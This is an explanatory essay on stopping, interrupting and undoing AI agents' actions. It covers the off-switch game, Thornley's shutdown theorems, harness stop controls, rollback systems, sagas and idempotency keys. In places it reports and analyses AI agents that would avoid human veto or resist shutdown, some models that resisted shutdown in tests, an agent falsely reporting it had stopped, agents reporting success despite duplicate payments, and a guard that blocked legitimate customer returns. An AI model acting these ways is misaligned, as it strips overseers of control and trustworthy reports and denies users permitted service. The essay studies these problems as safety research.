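Safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from past interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent that can already reason about its off switch would choose to leave it working. In the paper's model, the agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the agent off.

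Suppose Omar's agent is considering whether to renew a supply contract. It estimates an 80% chance that Omar wants the contract, in which case renewing it is worth €40 to him, and a 20% chance that he does not, in which case renewing it costs him €60. If the agent renews at once, the expected value is

$$0.8 \times 40 - 0.2 \times 60 = 20$$

If the agent asks first and Omar never makes a mistake, he allows a good renewal and blocks a bad one. A blocked renewal is worth nothing, so the expected value is 0.8 × €40 = €32. An agent that cares only about Omar's interests therefore does €12 better by letting him veto the renewal.

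Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who always chooses correctly is never worse for an agent than acting alone. Deferring is better whenever the agent is unsure whether its action would turn out good or bad, because it learns from the person's choice.

Real people make mistakes. If Omar blocks a good renewal with probability *e* and allows a bad one with the same probability, deferring is worth

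$$0.8 \times 40(1-e) - 0.2 \times 60e = 32 - 44e$$

This exceeds 20 only when *e* is below about 0.27. At higher error rates, an agent acting in Omar's interest does better by not asking him.

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals affect the agent's incentives differently. If Omar is tired of prompts and approves everything, deferring to him is worth 32 − 12 = 20, the same as acting at once. Approval fatigue makes asking him useless, but it gives the agent no reason to bypass him. If he blocks every bad renewal but also refuses more than 37.5% of the good ones, the agent does better without him. In this model, an agent's reason to avoid oversight comes from people blocking actions they would have wanted.

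An agent also has less reason to defer when it is confident. If it were certain that the renewal was worth €40, any chance of a mistaken refusal would make asking worse than going ahead. Ruth's agent had no doubt that she meant Tuesday, and an agent that is confidently wrong has the least reason to accept correction. Designers cannot solve this by making an agent doubt everything, because it would then be too unsure of what people want to be much use.

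Sometimes an agent should not defer to its user. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent that wrongly considers its user incompetent would reason in the same way.

The game covers a single decision, and the agent can learn what the person wants only from the person's choice. If the agent could learn this in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a version in which the person and the agent each know things the other does not, as Ruth knows her plans and her agent knows the flights. In this version, giving either of them more information can make the agent defer more or less. The game shows when deferring would make sense for an agent, but a particular agent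 may act differently, because language models do not necessarily work out expected values before they act.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers a wider class of agents, including those whose goals differ from their users'. The aim is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show why these requirements are hard to combine. In these theorems, "prefers" describes only how an agent acts.

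In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. If the agent prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers the outcome in which it shuts down, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
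- it prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better
- it thinks at least one step ahead
- shifting probability between outcomes it considers equally good makes no difference to it
- it does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows

This result would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why such an agent is hard to build if its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two prospects, it either prefers one or considers them exactly equal. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the runs are the same length. If it considers three facts in a short run exactly as good as three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent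 can be neutral about at most six of them. In the other cases, it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

The third theorem concerns patience, the willingness to give up something now for more later. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Under Thornley's assumptions, it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. More patient agents will sacrifice more to control whether the button is pressed, but an agent without patience is little use for long tasks.

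A designer can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if they are sure that the agent violates at least one of the assumptions. The last assumption is the obvious candidate, since developers could train agents not to interfere with the button, but Thornley doubts that this would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or it might interfere anyway when the stakes were high. Nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either possibility.

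#### Does a request change the result?

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog may prefer to eat something it has found, but still drop it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could do harm. It also gives an agent that respects people's wishes a new reason to comply, so the agent would not be indifferent to whether it had interfered with the button.

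The objection shows that the theorems alone do not establish that agents will defy a request to stop. But Thorstad is mainly concerned with whether people could stop an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. In that case, a request to stop would be a strong warning. Ordinary users stop agents for many reasons, including impatience, so an agent can infer much less about possible harm when a user presses Stop. An agent that respected people's wishes would comply anyway, but the user would then be relying on developers to have successfully trained it to respect them, and Thornley's doubts about training apply here too.

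Thornley proposes avoiding the problem by giving up completeness. The agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would have no reason to make a run longer or shorter. Cullen and colleagues have trained agents to behave this way in simple games. Thorstad argues that this approach has a serious drawback. In one game, an agent can collect an extra coin by making the game last longer. An ordinary agent does so, but an agent trained this way picks the short game half the time, however many coins the long one offers. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown and how much harm they could do by resisting.

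### Stopping without the agent's cooperation

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions often reduced or eliminated the resistance. The tests do not measure how often agents resist in ordinary use. But a user pressing Stop cannot tell whether the model will comply on that task, and the theory gives no general assurance that it will. Perez concludes that engineering research on resistance has made real progress but has "stopped short of a robust solution".

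Even a fully cooperative agent may fail to shut down completely. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey a shutdown command from the shutdown itself, which includes stopping any subagents. An agent could accept the command and report that it had stopped while a subagent kept booking hotels.

A stop command should therefore act on the harness and on any gates outside it, which can refuse tool calls regardless of how the model replies. The agent should not have permission to change these controls. This matters most for coding agents, which often run on the same machine as their harness and can edit files there. After the stop, a cooperative agent can still help by explaining what it was doing and which steps it left unfinished.

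The same arrangement can make redirection safer. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) proposes a way for the software running an agent to replace a plan during a run without relying on the model's cooperation. The software withdraws the old plan's authority, so any further output from it has no effect, but keeps the background information that the new plan can reuse.

If Ruth's harness had worked this way, her 10:03 message could have blocked every further action based on Tuesday before the model read it. The model would then have drawn up a plan for Thursday. If it had misunderstood her again, she would have had to reject a second bad plan, but the client would not have received an email about the first.

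## Restoring saved state

Ruth's correction at 10:03 could have stopped the email, but the agent had already cancelled her Wednesday flight. Rollback can reverse some actions that have already taken effect by restoring a saved state, which is a stored copy of files, data or agent context, often called a checkpoint in the literature. It works fully only where the agent's system controls everything that has changed. It therefore can't fully undo a flight cancellation, but it can undo much of what a coding agent does in a project folder.

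### How a rollback works

Suppose Omar asks his agent to reorganise the product files for his shop. At the fourth step, the agent runs an import program with the wrong setting, which damages some of the files. At the ninth, it realises that it cannot finish. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that would handle this as follows:

1. Before each request to the model, the harness saves two things together: the agent's context, meaning the instructions, replies and tool results so far, and the contents of the working folder.
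2. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it requests a list of saved states, with a summary of what happened after each one.
3. It chooses the state just before the faulty import and writes a note about what went wrong.
4. The harness ends the run and restores the folder. It deletes any files the agent has created since that point, brings back deleted ones and reverses edits.
5. It reloads the context from the same point, adds the note and queries the model again.

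The harness takes the results of the steps before the import from the log. It does not rerun those steps, because doing so could send a second email or make a second payment.

AgentRewind restores only the working folder and the agent's context. It would therefore restore a database that the agent keeps as a file in that folder, but not one that runs as a separate service. A separate database needs its own backups, or transactions, which are groups of changes that the database can cancel together before it makes them final.

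The best restore point is the latest one that does not contain the cause of the failure, because going back further discards good work. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) divides the search for this point into two stages. A model first identifies the stretch of the run where things probably went wrong, then compares the saved states within it. To catch problems that the agent overlooks, the model also reviews the run every four to eight steps, and sooner if the previous review raised doubts.

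### Why the parts have to match

If the harness restored Omar's files but not the agent's context, the agent would still have a record of edits that no longer exist, and might build on them. If it restored only the context, the agent would find damaged files and have no record of the import that damaged them.

Running programs cause the same difficulty, because they keep data in memory. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that a program that survives a rollback of the files may keep using file contents that are no longer on the disk. Restoring only the program leaves its memory referring to files that have since changed. Restarting the program avoids the mismatch but loses whatever it was doing, such as a half-finished debugging session.

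DeltaBox therefore saves files and programs together, between actions, when the agent is idle. When restoring, it resumes the program only after the files are back in place. To make this fast, it saves only what has changed. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analysed, a step changed on average about 12% of the program's memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and starts a new layer on top, so it can restore the files by switching back to an older set of layers. It also keeps a frozen duplicate of the program that it can copy when needed.

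Dong and colleagues replayed recorded software-repair runs in which an agent tried different approaches and backtracked, with about 26 saves and 28 restores per run. DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save and 1.86 milliseconds to restore, and all the saving happened while the agent was already waiting for the model. E2B, an existing system for running agents in isolation, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 milliseconds to restore. Copying the files back and repeating every earlier command took about 14 seconds per restore.

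A person who pressed Undo would hardly notice the difference between 2 and 425 milliseconds. The time it takes to save matters more, because it limits how often a harness can save without delaying the task too much. At 1.07 seconds each, saving after every one of 300 actions would add more than five minutes to a task. A harness that saved less often to avoid the delay would have fewer restore points, so a rollback would discard more good work.

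### Rollback as a way to finish tasks

Most experiments on rollback measure whether it helps agents complete more tasks. Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. Whenever the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement the work failed. A run ended in failure if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

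| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Continue, while a second model blocks actions it considers unsafe | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

With the smaller model, AgentRewind's lead over starting again was not statistically significant.

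One task illustrates the advantage of returning to a point partway through. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files without altering them. Six of the files were deliberately malformed. In two of the runs, the agent chose a wrong setting that overwrote all six. In one, it continued and made new malformed files, but they did not match the originals. In the other, it used AgentRewind to return to the moment before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and finished the task. In a third run, the agent started again from the beginning, which recovered the original files each time but lost its repairs, and it failed after 26 restarts.

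Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the rollback to see how much each contributed. When they restored GPT-5.4's files but not its context, it completed 65.9% of tasks, little better than with no rollback. When they restored its context but not its files, it completed only 43.9%, far worse than with no rollback. Restoring both but leaving out the note about the failed attempt also did badly, at 51.2%.

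These tasks suit rollback well, since many involve operations that are hard to reverse and the agent learns promptly that its work has failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the completion rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Of 50 runs that were already stuck, it rescued only 30%, compared with 8% when the agent simply continued.

#### Keeping the lesson

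The note is useful only if it remains true after the restore. If Omar's agent notes that the import program rejects prices containing commas, that will still be true after a rollback, but a note that the kettles are in the new folder will be false because the rollback has moved them back. Yu and colleagues' system keeps facts about how the environment behaves, routes that worked earlier and the reason the last attempt failed. It leaves out claims about the current state, which the agent has to check again.

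They tested this on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, using the model DeepSeek-V3:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 67.9% |
| Rollback without lessons | 69.4% |
| Lessons without rollback | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Each part achieved little alone. Across three models and three sets of tasks, the combination had the highest success rate in eight of nine comparisons, and it rolled back about once per task on average. Rolling back more often did not always give better results. GA-Rollback, an older method, rolled back about three times per task on ScienceWorld, but with DeepSeek-V3 it completed only 53.5% of the tasks there, fewer than the agent with no recovery method.

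#### An undo agent for cloud services

An agent that repairs a live cloud service cannot work on a private copy, as a coding agent can with its files. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of agents for such repairs, including one used only to undo them. Before the system changes something, it adds a record of that thing's current state to a stack. To undo a repair, it works through the stack from the newest record to the oldest.

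A fixed rule decides whether to keep a repair. The system calculates a severity score,

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines and the *w*s are weights. It keeps the repair if the score is no higher than before. If a failed upgrade raises the score from 15 to 30, the undo agent returns the service to its earlier state, with a score of 15.

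The rule works only if every change has a reliable undo. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it cannot reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For instance, if an agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to backup storage instead. Each repair attempt can contain at most 20 commands. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult in practice, especially when a repair affects outside systems.

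On 13 repair problems, STRATUS solved 9 (69.2%) when it could undo a failed attempt before trying again, 3 when it tried again without undoing, and 2 with a single attempt. The exact rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform, because the sample is small and the agents ran on the older GPT-4o. But the difference between 9 and 3 suggests that failed repairs left the service harder to fix.

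#### Failures that a restore would repeat

Rollback cannot help if the agent then makes the same mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed 95 failed runs by groups of agents. They estimated that restoring the agents' own state to just before the first error would have been enough to fix 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so a restored run would have repeated it. These figures are rough because a language model made the judgements and nobody reran the tasks from a restored state.

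The result explains why notes matter so much in the other experiments. It also suggests that involving the user helps, because the user can correct a faulty instruction before the agent resumes. If Ruth's agent had returned to its 10:01 state and interpreted "back a day" the same way, it would have bought another Tuesday ticket.

### Rollback at a person's request

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to roll back, while Yu and colleagues' system leaves the decision to a reviewing model and STRATUS uses a severity score. All three use rollback to finish the task, but a person may want to reverse a task that the agent has finished successfully. Ruth's agent was never stuck, so it would have had no reason to roll back. STRATUS would keep an unwanted change that triggered no alert. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery separately from the ability to do the task, but it also concerns agents recovering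 from faults during a run.

A person who wants to undo an agent's work needs to find the right restore point, know what else a restore would change, and be able to keep the parts they like. High completion rates in these experiments do not show that a system meets any of those needs.

#### Rewind features in coding agents

Several coding agents let users restore earlier versions of their files, but these features differ in what they cover. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, rewinding cannot undo file changes made by Bash commands, which the agent runs on the command line, so it does not restore a file deleted this way. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, describes a partial exception for files that the agent's editing tools had also modified.

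According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, Cline, another coding agent, covers more by saving the project's files after every command as well as every edit. The table also includes Kiro's command-line tool and Command Code.

| Product | When it saves | What a restore changes | What it does not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Before an editing tool changes a file, with each prompt as a restore point | Files changed with the editing tools | Most changes made by Bash commands, and edits by subagents |
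| Cline | Whenever it changes a file or runs a command | Project files | The conversation, which it deliberately keeps |
| Kiro | At points during a chat session, once the user has turned the feature on | Files | Changes from other sessions |
| Command Code | With each message from the user | Files and the conversation, by removing later messages | Files over 10 MB, and changes from other sessions |

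Pressing "restore" may therefore have different results in each of these products. Keeping the conversation, as Cline does, preserves what the user and agent have worked out together. It also creates the mismatch that hurt GPT-5.4 in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment, so the user would be wise to tell the agent which changes are gone.

Cline's documentation also claims that the cost of a mistake "drops to nearly zero". That is reasonable for a bad edit to a project file, but restoring the project does not recall a sent message or undo a change on another company's server.

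#### Rollback for agents with memory

Rollback is also harder when an agent remembers things between tasks. Suppose Ruth's agent concludes from the mistaken booking that she prefers to travel on Tuesdays, and stores this preference. Restoring her calendar would leave the preference in place, and next month the agent might choose a Tuesday again. A full rollback would have to remove the preference and find any later decisions that relied on it.

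*Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks and found that only 27, about 6%, offered "any rollback mechanism for state-affected decisions". By comparison, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. The survey's definition of rollback includes reversing decisions that relied on stored information, not only restoring files. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information became corrupted, or what resources it required.

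The survey included extra searches for work on rollback and related topics, so a careless search is unlikely to explain the low count. A second coder also checked a sample of 236 works and mostly agreed on which topics each one covered. But the 6% is a share of publications, and the share of agents in use that have an undo feature may differ.

### When other people have edited the file

A restore can also erase changes the agent didn't make. Suppose Omar and his colleague Lena share a price list. Yesterday Omar's agent wrongly raised three prices by 10%. This morning, before anyone noticed, Lena lowered the prices of a lamp and a fan. If Omar now restores the copy saved before the agent's changes, he corrects the agent's mistake but also erases Lena's changes.

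A version check prevents this. The system gives the file a new version number with every save. The saved copy is version 41, the agent's edit produced version 42 and Lena's edits produced version 43. When Omar asks for a restore, the system checks whether the file is still at version 42, as the agent left it. Because the file is now at version 43, the system compares the items one by one instead of replacing the whole file.

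| Item | Saved copy | After the agent's edit | Now | What the restore should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | €30 | €33 | €33 | Return it to €30 |
| Toaster | €40 | €44 | €44 | Return it to €40 |
| Lamp | €20 | €22 | €11 | Leave it and ask Lena |
| Fan | €50 | €50 | €45 | Leave it, because the agent never changed it |

The system can safely reverse the agent's change to an item if nobody has edited that item since. It can check this using a separate version number for each item, which changes with every edit. Comparing prices alone would miss Lena's edit if she had checked the toaster and deliberately set it to €44, the same price the agent set. The system also has to check the version and write the old price in one indivisible step, so that Lena can't save a change between the two.

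Another option is to lock the file so that nobody else can edit it. STRATUS uses a lock so that only one of its agents changes the service at a time. That suits a repair lasting minutes, but Omar did not notice the mistake until the next day, and a lock would have kept Lena out of the price list all that time. Ruth's calendar has the same problem, because restoring it to 10:03 would erase the booking her colleague made at 10:06.

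Even a careful version check cannot determine whether a later edit depends on the agent's mistake. Lena meant to sell the lamp at half price, but her €11 is half of the agent's wrong price of €22, and half of the correct price is €10. The system can show her the history, but she has to decide what the lamp should cost. Restoring the price list also would not refund the extra €3 to a customer who bought a kettle for €33 this morning.

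## Repairing effects outside the agent's own system

Omar cannot repay the kettle customer's €3 by restoring a saved state, because two banks he does not control have recorded the sale. Email has the same limit. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, points out that Gmail's undo button works for up to 30 seconds only because Gmail has not yet delivered the message. After delivery, the recipient may have read and acted on it.

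Such effects require compensation, such as refunding the €3 or sending a corrected email, and the agent first has to find everyone it affected. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the record of each sale in Omar's shop included the version number of the price list used for it, he could look up every customer who had paid a wrong price.

### Compensation in reverse order

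The standard method for compensating a long task comes from database research. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed a way to keep long database jobs from delaying other jobs. A long job is split into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and other jobs can run between them. If the saga cannot be completed, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the effects of the transactions that succeeded.

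Suppose a saga has steps $T_1$ to $T_n$, and each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails without taking effect, the full sequence is

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that opened an account with a supplier and placed an order through it must cancel the order before closing the account.

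Unlike a rollback, a saga does not erase what happened between a step and its compensation. A hotel that receives a booking and then a cancellation may have turned away another guest, and it may keep a fee. A saga also compensates only when a step fails. None of the steps failed in Ruth's case, so somebody would have had to tell the system to start compensating.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the method to groups of agents. One of its examples is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings: a flight, a hotel in Berlin, a train, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the train is unavailable, the system cancels the Berlin hotel and then the flight, and replans the affected part of the trip. To do this, it needs confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and a record of which bookings depend on which. SagaLLM stores these outside the model's context because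 models lose track of details in long tasks.

The experiments tested this record-keeping more than the compensation. In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four models planning problems such as getting wedding guests, clothes and a gift to a venue by 3 pm. When a traffic alert arrived at 1 pm in one problem, DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set out for the airport after the alert, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent with a faulty record of its own actions might cancel the wrong bookings. SagaLLM's log is meant to prevent this, but Chang and Geng report example schedules, not success rates. Their agents also never made or cancelled a real booking.

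### Steps that nobody can compensate

Many actions have no compensating step. Waghmare and Sufi drafted recoverability labels for 536 agent tools and put 115 of the 203 that change something in the least recoverable class. That share is uncertain, because when Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the tools as harder to undo than the draft labels had.

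*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that looks for a compensating action for each tool and, if it finds none, assumes that the tool has no side effects. That assumption is reasonable for a flight search. But if an email tool has no compensating action, the system would send the email like any other step and skip it without warning during a later repair.

#### Refusing the step

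*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, with a system that sits between the agent and outside services and rejects any request it cannot make reversible. When the agent changes a database, Planarian copies the affected rows beforehand and records which rows the change touched, all in one transaction. To roll back, it runs the compensations in reverse order and then restores the agent's local files from a snapshot.

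On 50 database tasks, this added 3% to completion time. The researchers measured speed by replaying recorded requests, so the test does not show whether users would get back what they wanted. The prototype can compensate only for database changes, and it relies on nobody else changing the same data, which would not be true of the price list Omar shares with Lena. If Ruth's firm applied the rule strictly, her agent could never write to the client.

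A less absolute version scores how well someone could undo each action. In Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, a person first records which tools undo which others, and how completely. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR looks for a sequence of undoing steps and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

Here π is the sequence and φ(*u*) is the score of step *u*. An exact reversal scores close to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an action that nobody can undo scores 0. POLAR blocks the action if the score is below 0.8 or if it finds no sequence.

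Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Weaker models gained most, mainly on airline tasks, where the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.35 to 0.46 while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In the shop, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may legitimately have requested.

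It is also unclear whether looking for an undo sequence helped. In a separate set of runs, the full system raised Qwen3-8B's airline score by 0.080. A version with no usable undo steps, which therefore refused nearly every change, raised it by 0.087. These scores measure task completion, so they cannot show how much harm the refusals prevented.

#### Leaving it until last

An agent can avoid both silent gaps and blanket refusals by taking the irreversible step only after the others have succeeded. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through immediately because the agent can cancel them. Atomix holds the email and notifies the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the email.

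Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on 30 retail tasks, with a deliberately harsh 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. The agent finished 17 tasks without leaving duplicates or other residue, compared with two or fewer under an ordinary saga and most of the other methods. Replaying the task from a saved state achieved 16, so this test does not show that Atomix is better than replay. A test with emails separated the two more clearly in principle, because replay cannot recall a sent message. Atomix released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones, which it can do only if someone has correctly labelled email as irreversible.

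Atomix would still have released Ruth's email, because all her agent's bookings succeeded.

#### When the compensation fails

Compensations can fail too. The airline's website may be down, or the refund deadline may have passed. The system can try again, but if that does not work, a person has to take over and needs to know which effects remain. If Ruth saw only "Undo failed", she would not know whether she held two tickets, one or none. After abandoning a task, Atomix therefore records whether it undid each effect cleanly, released it and could not recall it, or left it unresolved, and it reports the last two outcomes to an operator.

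### Paying twice

Sagas rely on a record of which steps took effect. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen without one. An agent transfers $500 to Bob under a reference number it has generated, and crashes just after the bank accepts the payment. The harness restores the state saved before the transfer, which contains no record of the payment, so the agent pays again.

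An ordinary program would normally send the same reference, and the bank would recognise the repeat. A language model writes the request again with a new reference, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Bob receives $1,000. Zheng and colleagues reproduced this with a simulated bank and the model Qwen3-32B. The model paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten runs without one.

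They also surveyed problem reports and documentation for 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, and found that none guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. Some reports concern replay faults like those Khan measured. Google's documentation for its agent toolkit warns that rewinding does not undo outside effects. The survey shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs, because the number of reports also depends on how many people use each product.

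#### Keys that identify an action

A reference used in this way is called an idempotency key. The service carries out the first request with a given key and answers any repeat with the stored result. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much these keys help in simulated billing, email, social media and similar services.

When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing and they repeated the action in 56% of runs. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request may take. Until a delayed request arrives, the agent cannot tell it from a lost one, so an agent that eventually retries lost requests will also duplicate any request that is delayed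 long enough.

Waiting longer before checking helped but made runs slow. With highly variable delays, a policy of waiting an hour avoided duplicates and completed the task in 84% of runs, and runs took about 50 simulated minutes on average. When every action accepted a key and software attached it, the success rate was 94% and the average time was a minute and a half. Across the faults Li tested with four models, offering keys on every action cut the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The agent reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate, so users would not have learned of most duplicates from it.

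Li's agents usually reused the original key, unlike the agent that paid Bob twice. They probably did so because they could still see their first request, which a restore removes from the agent's context. But some models generate new keys even without a restore. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports this from a pilot of 17 cases with a small model, in which keys did not detectably reduce harm.

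Their main study examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. This recovery did further harm in 30 of 143 such cases. The estimated rate across the full set of recordings is 24.6%. Twenty of the 30 cases involved duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted something or took a wrong action for the first time, such as ordering the wrong product, which no key would reliably prevent. Most cases came from a simulated shopping service and older or smaller models, so the rate may not apply to current agents.

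The harness could compute a key from the content of a request, so that two identical requests would have the same key. Trofimov and Novikov estimate that this would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But in 30 runs it would also have matched actions that the task required, because people sometimes need to do the same thing twice. If Omar wants to pay Bob $500 in both March and April, the bank must not ignore the second payment.

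#### The outbox

The safer option is for the harness to create one key for each intended action and store it where a restore cannot erase it. Programmers often use the outbox pattern for this:

1. The harness writes the payment and its key to a table called the outbox. In the same database transaction, it records that the step has begun.
2. A separate program reads the outbox and sends the payment with the key.
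3. When the bank confirms the payment, the program marks the entry as sent.
4. If the program crashes before marking the entry, it later sends the payment again with the same key.

The outbox keeps the harness from losing an intended payment, and the key lets the bank ignore a repeat. After a restore, the harness has to match the agent's new request to the existing entry. ACRFence proposes using a second model for this step. If the recipient and amount were the same, the system would return the earlier result. If the recipient had changed, it would block the payment until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. Zheng and colleagues have not built this system, and the second model could misjudge a request.

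For services that do not accept keys, *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) recommends recording each attempt before sending it. If a crash leaves an attempt without a result, the harness stops and asks an operator what to do. This prevents the harness from silently causing a duplicate, though the operator can still cause one by wrongly deciding that the first attempt failed.

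### What Ruth's mistake costs

Suppose Ruth doesn't notice the wrong date until the following afternoon. By then, the free cancellation period for the Tuesday ticket has ended, and her colleague has the Thursday room. She decides to travel on Wednesday after all and asks her agent to put everything back. Running the compensations in reverse would give the following results (the prices are invented).

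| Original action | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release the room | Book it again for Wednesday | Works only if nobody else has taken it |
| Email the client | Send a correction | The client has to rearrange the week a second time |
| Buy the Tuesday ticket | Cancel it | A fee of €90 |
| Cancel the Wednesday flight | Buy a new Wednesday ticket | €110 more than the refund for the old one |

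Ruth's firm loses €200 (€90 + €110). The total leaves out the client's time and the cost of another room if someone has taken the old one.

Strict reverse order is also risky here because the agent would cancel the Tuesday ticket before checking whether it could still buy a seat on Wednesday. It should check the seat and the room first, tell the client as soon as it knows Wednesday is possible, and cancel the Tuesday ticket last.

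Ordering the steps better at the start would have reduced the loss. In the plan with approval gates, the agent buys the new ticket, waits for Ruth to approve the email, and keeps the Wednesday flight and room until the client agrees. If Ruth had not looked at the approval request until the following afternoon, she would still have had the flight and room, and the client would have heard nothing. She would have lost only the €90 fee, or nothing if she had looked before 10:03 that morning.

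Leaving irreversible steps until last is not always best, however, because one of them may reveal that the plan will not work. Let $q_i$ be the chance that step *i* fails, and $c_i$ the cost of undoing it. If the agent does step *i* and then step *j*, it has to undo *i* when *i* succeeds and *j* fails. Step *i* should therefore come first if

$$(1-q_i)\,q_j\,c_i < (1-q_j)\,q_i\,c_j$$

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent cannot buy the ticket and a 30% chance that the client rejects the new date. Cancelling the ticket costs €90, and apologising to the client costs €5 in time. If the agent buys the ticket first, the expected cost is 0.98 × 0.3 × €90, or about €26. If it emails the client first, the expected cost is 0.7 × 0.02 × €5, or €0.07. The agent should therefore email first, even though it cannot unsend the email. But if cancellation is free for a day and the client replies within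 that time, buying first costs nothing and secures a seat.

### When someone else provides the undo

These costs depend heavily on what the airline allows. TinyFish argues that price is a poor guide to which actions an agent may take alone, because a $4,000 hotel booking with free cancellation is easier to reverse than an automated reply that costs $4. Merchants, card companies and legislators have created many ways to reverse a purchase, but most of these methods predate AI agents.

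Refund windows are the most useful remedy for an agent's mistakes because the buyer does not have to give a reason. According to TinyFish, US rules give people who book directly with an airline 24 hours to cancel without a penalty if the flight is more than a week away. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. That right does not cover flights or hotel rooms for specific dates, and it would not apply to Ruth, who was buying for her firm.

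#### Card disputes

A cardholder can dispute a charge, but needs a recognised ground. US credit card law defines unauthorised use as use by someone who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Ruth told her agent to change the trip and gave it the means to pay. The card issuer could reasonably reply that the agent had authority to buy a ticket, even though it bought one for the wrong day. She would have a stronger case if the agent had bought something unrelated to the trip.

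Ruth would also struggle to claim that the airline failed to deliver what it sold, because it is offering the flight on the ticket. TinyFish notes that the card networks' published reasons for disputes don't cover a purchase that was merely a bad choice. She would have a stronger case if the agent's payment went through twice, since she asked for only one ticket.

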